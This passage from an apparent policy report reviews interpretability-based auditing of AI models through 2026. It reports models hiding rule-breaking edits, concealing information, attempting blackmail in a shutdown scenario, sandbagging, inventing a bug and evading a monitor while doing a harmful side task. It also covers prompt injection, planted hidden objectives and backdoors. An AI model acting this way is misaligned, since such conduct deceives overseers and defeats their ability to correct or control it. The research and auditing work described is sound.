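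The intervention may instead have impaired the model's reasoning, since the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something related to good conduct. The random controls make it less likely that any strong intervention would have had the same effect, but they don't rule out either explanation. The researchers also tuned the strength of the intervention by trial and error to get the largest effects they could without making the output incoherent. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results obtained this way, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test.

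The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when left unaltered. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, ten for each scenario, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, feature activity predicted which responses would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain a small part of the model's behaviour.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* suggests that the model may have learned to recognise a set-up and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. Anthropic preferred a milder explanation, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. It found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, though it called these experiments "far from airtight". It also thought the model might have been able to recognise tests from early in this stage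 of training, and that this recognition only became more prominent later. The experiments show that recognition affects behaviour but not how, so they do not decide between these explanations.

Anthropic concluded that recognition explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. This seems right, since even under the most effective intervention the model misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4. The company recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. Five months later, its policy included a vaguer version of this recommendation as a company plan.

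### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because it no longer trusted them to represent what the model would do in a real situation. The tests were scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku often said it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them without saying so.

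Anthropic then changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the 100 in the study. It left such scenarios out for Opus 4.5, along with other material that it suspected of encouraging the model to look for tests. It did not penalise the model for recognising a test, which could have taught it to recognise tests without saying so. This is consistent with Amodei's advice against training on the output of interpretability tools.

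This is the clearest case in which evidence from a model's internals contributed to a developer's decision. But the model's own remarks also supported that decision, so Anthropic might have made the change without examining its internals. The change only partly worked. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, although inhibiting the relevant directions had less effect on its behaviour. Anthropic took the smaller effect as a sign that recognising tests mattered less to the new model's behaviour. The comparison is loose because the researchers used different directions and tests for the two models, and in some tests random directions changed the scores by similar amounts.

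The same autoencoder, which had about three million features, helped explain a worrying incident during training. An AI system auditing an early version of Opus 4.5 gave it invented news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model knew the user could not see its search results. It left the reports out and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field.

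The researchers concluded that the model had treated the reports as a prompt injection, which is text planted in what a model reads to hijack its instructions, but had also represented its silence as concealment. From the transcript alone, the model appears to lie to protect the company. As it read the reports, however, a feature for prompt injections became active. A feature for ignoring prompt injections activated next, together with one for "holding back one's true thoughts". The researchers then found the same pattern in other training transcripts. Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injections, and the researchers called for more research on that training.

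A behavioural check supported this interpretation. When the researchers asked the model to continue a document analysing the transcript, 12 of 30 continuations mentioned that the omission could seem deceptive.

A feature's label summarises the texts that activate it, which may not be enough to show what the feature does in a particular conversation. For example, a feature for fraud and deception also activated when a user asked Opus 4.5 to help practise customer service calls. The model might have represented the role as deceptive, or it might have been checking for deception so that it could refuse if necessary. Anthropic could not rule out either explanation.

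One investigation of Opus 4.5 was directly relevant to capability thresholds because it looked for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of this, but acknowledged that this would probably miss subtle underperformance that Opus 4.5 never put into words. Researchers therefore gave Opus 4.5 two sets of questions about laboratory protocols and cloning while inhibiting its internal directions for recognising tests and for refusing requests. Its scores did not change significantly.

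This investigation is a small, real counterpart to the hypothetical experiment on hidden abilities that Anthropic described in *Three Sketches*. It provides some evidence that Opus 4.5 was not deliberately underperforming, but it covers only two kinds of question and assumes that the intervention would have brought out any hidden ability. Anthropic called it preliminary.

### Wider use in 2026

In its February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used interpretability to investigate particular problems. The methods included sparse autoencoder features, graphs of which features activate others, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

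Researchers also repeated the inhibition experiment. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, according to the result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also run this check in real use. Mowshowitz thought it should be fairly easy to find out which is true.

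He also notes that the intervention made the model talk less about tests but often had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them. If so, experiments of this kind may understate how much that recognition affects behaviour, and a null result, like the one on the biology questions for Opus 4.5, is weaker evidence.

Anthropic looked more systematically for unspoken recognition of tests in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. The system card has separate sections on measuring this recognition, inhibiting it, and searching training transcripts for signs that the model was silently thinking about how it would be graded. Internal signs of recognition appeared in roughly 29% of the main behavioural tests. Anthropic also ran a monitor during training. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's notes on the card, the monitor regularly sampled transcripts and looked at features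 for deception, distress, recognition of tests and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

hugobowne, in *White-Box Interpretability*, describes two further methods. Researchers trained an earlier version of the model to translate activations into English, which makes them easier to read but can produce invented explanations. The researchers trusted a concept more if it kept appearing at different points in a text. They also steered the model along directions for emotions and found, rather surprisingly, that positive emotions made destructive actions more common while negative ones reduced them.

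In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, reports one case in which the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, though someone reading the transcript could have suspected concealment without looking at the features.

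Later cards suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. If this ability keeps improving, developers will have more reason to look for evidence other than behaviour in tests.

### Written reasoning as a substitute

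Many developers rely on a model's chain of thought, which is easier to obtain than evidence from its internals. A chain of thought is text that the model produces, so it is behavioural evidence, even though it can look like a view into the model. It may leave out something that influenced the model's answer.

One test measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, once with a clue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the clue changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention the clue. Anthropic found that Opus 4 sometimes mentioned it but was "far from perfectly faithful". Opus 4 also followed clues much less often than its predecessors, which left fewer cases to judge it by.

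A second worry is that the reasoning text might contain a code. For example, a model might use the choice between bullet points and numbers to store information for later. To check for this in Opus 4.5, Anthropic had another model paraphrase the reasoning in 11,000 solutions to maths problems, which should have destroyed most codes. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies performed about equally well in a maths competition, so the useful content was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code in mathematical reasoning, but it does not show that the text includes everything that affected the answer.

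Even incomplete reasoning can be very useful to a monitor. In one set of tests, Anthropic told its models to carry out a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 1.5% of cases when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 43% when it could not. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 7.7% of cases with its reasoning visible. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's 1.5% to mistakes by the monitor, but regarded Opus 4.5's higher rate as a real improvement in subtlety.

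This advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's. Activations do not depend in the same way on what the model writes, but the experiments on Anthropic's models show that they are hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it had no good way to decide how far to trust a monitor that reads reasoning.

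### Probes in misuse filters

Developers also use activations to block dangerous answers. The filters released with Opus 4 were separate language models, which have to process the text again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of these filters added 23.7% more computation. A probe avoids most of this extra computation because it uses activations that the main model has already computed.

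*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a model with *L* layers and *d* activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 2*Ld* operations per token. The example in the paper has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

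The probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as trained language-model classifiers. The researchers adjusted every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so no method gained an advantage by blocking more. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the researchers tested a fixed set of jailbreaks, and attackers who keep adapting to a probe might do better.

Like OpenAI's activation classifiers, these probes let developers make practical use of evidence from a model's internals with almost no understanding of how the model works.

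Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic added six cybersecurity probes with that model to detect misuse. "Probes" may mean classifiers of this kind or some other detector.

### Checking what developers report

Nearly all the internal findings come from the company that built and sells the models. Anthropic chose which features to investigate, how strongly to steer and which examples to print, and an automated system wrote most of the feature labels for Sonnet 4.5. The company has published results that reflect poorly on its models, which makes deliberate selection less of a worry, but researchers can still mislead themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without access to the models' activations.

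Outside reviewers have checked some of the conclusions by other methods. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to recognising tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's internal finding but does not verify the features or the steering.

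Anthropic has also used interpretability in its formal arguments about risk. In a report on sabotage, it lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among seven lines of support for the claim that its model could not undermine the alignment assessment. The others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. With six other lines of support, the argument might well have held up without the interpretability work.

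METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed with some of the supporting claims, thought that other undetected misbehaviour might exist, and recommended deeper study of whether models recognise tests or obscure misaligned reasoning. The review is a useful check on the report's argument, but METR completed it after Anthropic had released the model. System cards generally come out with the model, which is also too late for outsiders to influence the release decision.

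Anthropic also had no rule for responding to a bad result. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. This is arguably more troubling than an ordinary mistake, but the company's policy did not specify how often it could happen before Anthropic would have to withhold a model.

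## Experiments on what interpretability tools can detect

When Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests without saying so, nobody knew in advance whether it did. If the researchers had found nothing, the model might have been sound, or the tools might have missed the problem. To tell these apart, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The results indicate how strict an interpretability requirement a developer could have met when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and how much that had changed by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

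### A planted objective

Two months before the release of Opus 4, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend bottled water or to recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

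Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. The game was meant to test whether people could discover it, both with access to the model's internals and with only its inputs and outputs. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams detected the objective.

That was a good result for a first attempt, but it is weak evidence of how much interpretability contributed. Auditors also had strong behavioural methods, such as making the model write the user's next message, which can reveal information it has learned to hide when writing as the assistant. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of different tools, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

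Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. An agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation.

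Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning the game. This is the clearest evidence that internal tools mattered in it. However, searching the data probably helps most when someone has written training material about the flaw. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such material to find. The researchers also developed their agents on the same game they used to test them, so even 13% may be too high.

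A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations, without looking inside the model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and code rigged to pass its tests, which are among the more dangerous of the ten.

### Internal and behavioural tools compared

A single planted objective might happen to suit one tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. They made one model for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours include a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing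 it. One of the two methods of training against confession penalised confessions directly and produced more secretive models.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Evidence | Success rate |
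|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. In each, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the model under investigation continued them, and the investigator read the results. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than plain chat, mainly because the investigator used them too little or too cautiously.

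Internal tools helped only with the easier models. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On the more secretive models, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did especially badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

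Internal tools helped detect one behaviour but were not the best choice. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, plain chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features for regulation and criticism of government raised that to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Two of the behavioural tools with a helper reached 15.

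Useful evidence did not always lead the investigator to an answer. In models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced features for the format of competitive programming problems, which bear directly on the cheating, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Because these results depend on both the tool and its user, they may underrate what an expert could do with the same features. They are still evidence against assuming that examining a model's internals will reveal more than talking to it thoroughly.

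The results were almost the reverse when the hidden behaviour was deliberate underperformance. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team at the institute trained five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were harmless decoys. A second team tried ten methods to tell them apart. Reading transcripts and prompting the models to admit underperforming were largely useless, because the first team had trained the underperformers to imitate weaker models very closely.

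Linear probes worked better at first. The second team used probes it had trained to separate true from false statements and others trained on models told to underperform. After the first team gave its models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, the probes began to raise false alarms, and the second team lost confidence in them.

Training the models on the test itself was the most effective method. A single example of a correct solution restored full performance in every case. This supports the argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that training can draw out an ability a model is hiding. Training was less useful for identifying the models that were hiding abilities, because harmless models also improved. The institute adds that such training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate.

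For judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, drawing out the ability matters more than detecting that the model is hiding it. A developer worried that Opus 4 or Astra was hiding knowledge of biology could have used this method without interpretability tools. But a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways, and training the behaviour away does not show whether the model ever had it.

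### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether the method could do anything useful that simpler methods could not, so they tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

The hard part was recognising unfamiliar prompts. The researchers disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks and made harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. They expected features to do well here because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

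The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

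The autoencoder caused part of the problem by losing information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructed activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations. Harmful intent may also be a fuzzy mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the method as one tool among others.

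The autoencoder did help the team check the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws, which presumably also improved the linear probe. But even for checking data, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods.

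These findings matter less for detecting hidden aims than for detecting misuse, because a developer has plenty of harmful requests to train a probe on but no examples of an aim that nobody suspects. An autoencoder might still reveal such an aim, as it revealed the question marks.

Later work has restored little of the original hope for sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that they recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where the researchers knew all of them. They also gave little benefit overall on the 56 models of *AuditBench*, though they did help with the models that opposed AI regulation. Meanwhile, developers have put probes into their products, and researchers have turned to tools that describe activations in words.

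Anthropic used one such tool, activation oracles, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that their oracles could describe information that a model had learned in further training and that was not in the prompt, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from such a model. In *AuditBench*, they were among the two strongest tools that examine a model's internals. But an oracle is a language model that nobody fully understands. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that have acquired blind spots for particular concepts through further training, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not prove that the concept is absent.

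### Reading words a model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't require training a second model to do the interpreting. The method is based on the idea that some of a model's internal states are ready to be put into words, even if those words never appear in its output.

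Suppose one nudges the activations *h* at layer *l* and token *t*. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the activations at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. For small nudges the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives describes it. The researchers average this matrix over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

*Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t*

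Multiplying a set of activations by *Jₗ* gives their typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this effect into a ranked list of words. Averaging across prompts removes the peculiarities of any one prompt and leaves what the activations would tend to make the model say in general.

The researchers tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words about tests and artificial situations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs,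 or about 7%.

This agrees with Anthropic's earlier experiments on the same model, which used different directions. In most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The lens also supported an earlier autoencoder finding about Claude Opus 4.5. When that model silently ignored invented news about Anthropic, the autoencoder had shown a feature for prompt injections, and the lens showed "injection" and "fraud".

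One of two experiments with planted flaws used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens ranked words such as "secretly" and "trick" high as the model began to answer, but it showed almost no such words in a clean version of the model. On prompts that did not involve coding, the lens showed nothing in either version.

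The other experiment used the same model as the hidden-objectives game of March 2025. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the tool's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared there for a version of the model without the planted objective. An older, simpler tool, which does not correct for later layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

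This is impressive because such a question has nothing to do with the objective. But the researchers already knew the objective and had chosen the two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them among more ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to guess that they mattered. The auditor also could not have told from the words which biases the model caters to, or that it hides doing so. The comparison shows that the lens can detect a trace of the objective, which is an easier task than the one the four teams faced.

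A clean reading from the lens is also weak evidence that a model has no misaligned reasoning. The lens currently finds mostly concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the states it reads, and they think a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass them. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using these states, it lost its more complex reasoning but still conversed normally. The lens is therefore better suited to detecting a model that deliberates about deception than one that deceives by habit.

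### Finding dangerous knowledge

Amodei hoped that looking inside a model might let a developer list its dangerous knowledge. This would have been the most relevant use of interpretability at the weapons threshold for Opus 4, but no published experiment appears to have done it.

The closest experiments involve much smaller secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret and compared internal and behavioural methods of extracting it. In one task, the secret is a single forbidden word, and the auditor knows beforehand that there is a secret and roughly what form it takes. Someone listing what a model knows about pathogens would have to find thousands of facts and also establish that the list was complete.

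In July 2026, Anthropic described another approach, which is to train a model so that knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses sits in separate modules that the developer can switch off. If this works in large models, developers will have less need to search for that knowledge. It does not help with models that have already been trained.

### What a clean scan is worth

An examination of a model's internals can be useful even if it sometimes fails, but how useful depends on its error rates. An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and that a scan finds 75% of flaws and falsely flags 5% of sound models. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw, and the scan misses 25 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound models. The probability that a model with a clean scan has the flaw is therefore

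25 / (25 + 855) ≈ 2.8%

so the scan has reduced the risk from 10% to less than a third of that. If the scan finds only 30% of flaws, it misses 70, and the probability becomes

70 / (70 + 855) ≈ 7.6%

which is not much better than no scan at all. The table adds a detection rate of 13%, the rate at which Anthropic's single agent won the hidden-objectives game, and shows what an alarm would mean in each case.

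| Flaws the scan finds | Chance of a flaw after a clean scan | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40.0% |
| 13% | 9.2% | 22.4% |

Even a weak scan can produce alarms worth investigating, but its clean results should give a developer little reassurance. When a scan has a detection rate of 30%, an alarm quadruples the probability of a flaw, while a clean result lowers it by only about a quarter.

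None of the experiments establishes these rates for a real model. Three successes by four teams would match the 75% figure, but even if the teams had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 99%. *AuditBench* is large enough to measure detection fairly well, but all its models have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

Anthropic has tested its pre-release audit as a whole, including on harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were easier to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide their sabotage. With only two benign models, the result is also compatible with a false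 alarm rate as high as 78%, at which the audit would still clear both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Detection rates for planted flaws could overstate or understate how often tools would detect natural ones, but there is more reason to think they overstate it. Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model a short period of narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's internal representations. A flaw that develops gradually during the main training could be spread much more widely.

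Even among planted flaws, the training method strongly affects how easily a flaw can be detected. Averaged over all tools, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which used models of about a billion parameters, similarly found that how easily interpretability tools can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it in. Nobody knows which training method best imitates a natural flaw in a far larger model.

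Researchers who plant a flaw also have a clean version of the model for comparison. The words "reward" and "bias" stood out partly because they never appeared in the version without the objective. When a flaw arises naturally, the developer can compare the model with an earlier snapshot or its predecessor, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but that earlier model may already have the flaw.

However, the AI Security Institute points out that its underperforming models only responded to a password, whereas a scheming model would have to reason about when and how to underperform, which might give it away. Results from the Jacobian lens offer some support for this. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked for and decided to invent one, a behaviour no one had planted. The lens showed "panic" at the moment of the decision and "fake" before any word about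 deception appeared in the model's text. But researchers had already noticed the behaviour in examples of this kind, so they are not evidence of how many others the tool would miss.

### Which requirements the tools could have supported

A disclosure rule was feasible in May 2025, since a developer can always report what it examined. Requiring an examination was also feasible, because Anthropic had the methods from the hidden-objectives game and ran small interpretability trials on Opus 4 itself. For hidden aims, the results available then would not have supported much more. A developer could have been asked to explain an alarming finding in its affirmative case, but it had almost no basis for claiming that an examination that found nothing alarming showed the model was safe.

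For misuse, by contrast, a regulator could have required a filter that reads activations and set a pass mark for it, because Google DeepMind's nearly perfect probe already existed. Such a rule would formally have counted as a set standard, though the separate classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4 did the same job by reading text.

By September 2026, the evidence supported using interpretability findings in the affirmative case about misalignment, provided that the developer treated them as one line of evidence and gave more weight to signs of a problem than to clean results. Several tools could now produce specific, testable leads, and in some cases two tools agreed about the same model. A standard that the model itself had to pass was not yet feasible, because no one knew how often the tools missed naturally occurring flaws.

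The models from *AuditBench* are public, which makes it more realistic to require auditors to find planted flaws at some minimum rate. On present results, though, a developer would do best on such a test with behavioural tools, so the rule would not necessarily lead anyone to look inside a model. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the internal part of an audit. Cywiński and colleagues noted in October 2025 that external auditors of unreleased models could generally see only the models' inputs and outputs.

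## What the dates show about understanding and capability

Interpretability tools improved between May 2025 and September 2026, but so did the models researchers wanted to examine with them. Amodei calls this "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". The dates of the policies, releases and experiments show fairly clearly which came first, but are much weaker evidence of how far understanding had fallen behind or why developers did not require it.

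### The order of events

The table counts calendar months from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

| Date | Event | Months from Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy mentions interpretability in its guess about ASL-4 | −20 |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 expects an affirmative case about misaligned goals but names no method | −7 |
| November 2024 | *Three Sketches* describes a safety case built on features | −6 |
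| March 2025 | First hidden-objectives game; Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders | −2 |
| 24 April 2025 | Amodei's essay | −1 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 as a precaution | 0 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology and chemistry as a precaution | 2 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the first extensive internal audit | 4 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity as a precaution | 9 |
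| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 names mechanistic interpretability among Anthropic's plans | 9 |
| July 2026 | The Jacobian lens | 14 |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | 16 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, Critical in cybersecurity | 17 |
| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic retires its roadmap goal on interpretability | 17 |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in cybersecurity | 18 |

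Anthropic's first policy connected interpretability with ASL-4, and Opus 4, released 20 months later, needed only ASL-3 safeguards, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic ignored a warning. In 2023, Anthropic correctly predicted that its ASL-3 commitments might become relevant "in the next year or two". It also warned that ASL-4 security would probably take new research and several years of planning. It gave no such estimate for interpretability, so there was no date by which understanding was supposed to catch up with capability.

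We can't learn much from the 28 days between Amodei's essay and the release of Opus 4. Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, and nobody could have developed a new examination in four weeks. The release also did not contradict the essay. Amodei was writing about systems far more powerful than Opus 4 when he called it "basically unacceptable" to be totally ignorant of how they work.

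Anthropic published the policy that named mechanistic interpretability about nine months after it released Opus 4. The practice preceded the policy, since Anthropic had used interpretability to audit Sonnet 4.5 five months earlier.

The gaps between successive threshold crossings were about two, seven, seven, one and one months. The shorter recent gaps are weak evidence of acceleration, because the last three models belong to one generation from one company and the earlier crossings involve different dangers. The best comparison is within cybersecurity at OpenAI, where models went from High to Critical in about seven months. Even this interval is uncertain, because the High classification was a precaution.

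### How the forecasts have done

Amodei's essay gives two timetables for interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own, more cautious bet was that a dependable "MRI for AI", which could diagnose problems even in very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The interpretability tools would arrive at about the same time as those systems if Anthropic meets its goal, but could arrive three to nine years after them on Amodei's timetable.

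By December 2026 the goal looked unlikely to be met on time. Experiments had not established how often any tool finds naturally occurring problems, so nobody could show that one finds most of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, includes a more modest goal, set in February 2026 and due on 1 October, to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts and high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying these techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

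Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. In the roadmap it published that day, Anthropic (2026) said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It did not say whether this evidence had added anything to the behavioural tests, which was the harder part of the goal. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

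Retiring the goal also made the company's policy vaguer, because the goal had provided much of the detail behind the promise to "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

It is too early to judge the five-to-ten-year bet. About 20 months had passed by December 2026, a third of the time to the earliest date. Amodei based the bet on the field's "current trajectory", which has since changed as researchers turned from sparse autoencoders to other tools. The newer tools are encouraging, but the earlier trend is a less reliable guide now that the methods have changed.

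Some interpretability researchers were already more pessimistic. A month before the essay, Google DeepMind's team had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads that team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current research, whether on models' internals or on their behaviour, was unlikely to produce highly reliable ways of detecting deception in superhuman systems. He still considered interpretability worthwhile as one layer of defence among several. The record to December 2026 fits his view better than it fits Anthropic's goal for 2027, but it doesn't really test his forecast, which concerns systems more advanced than today's.

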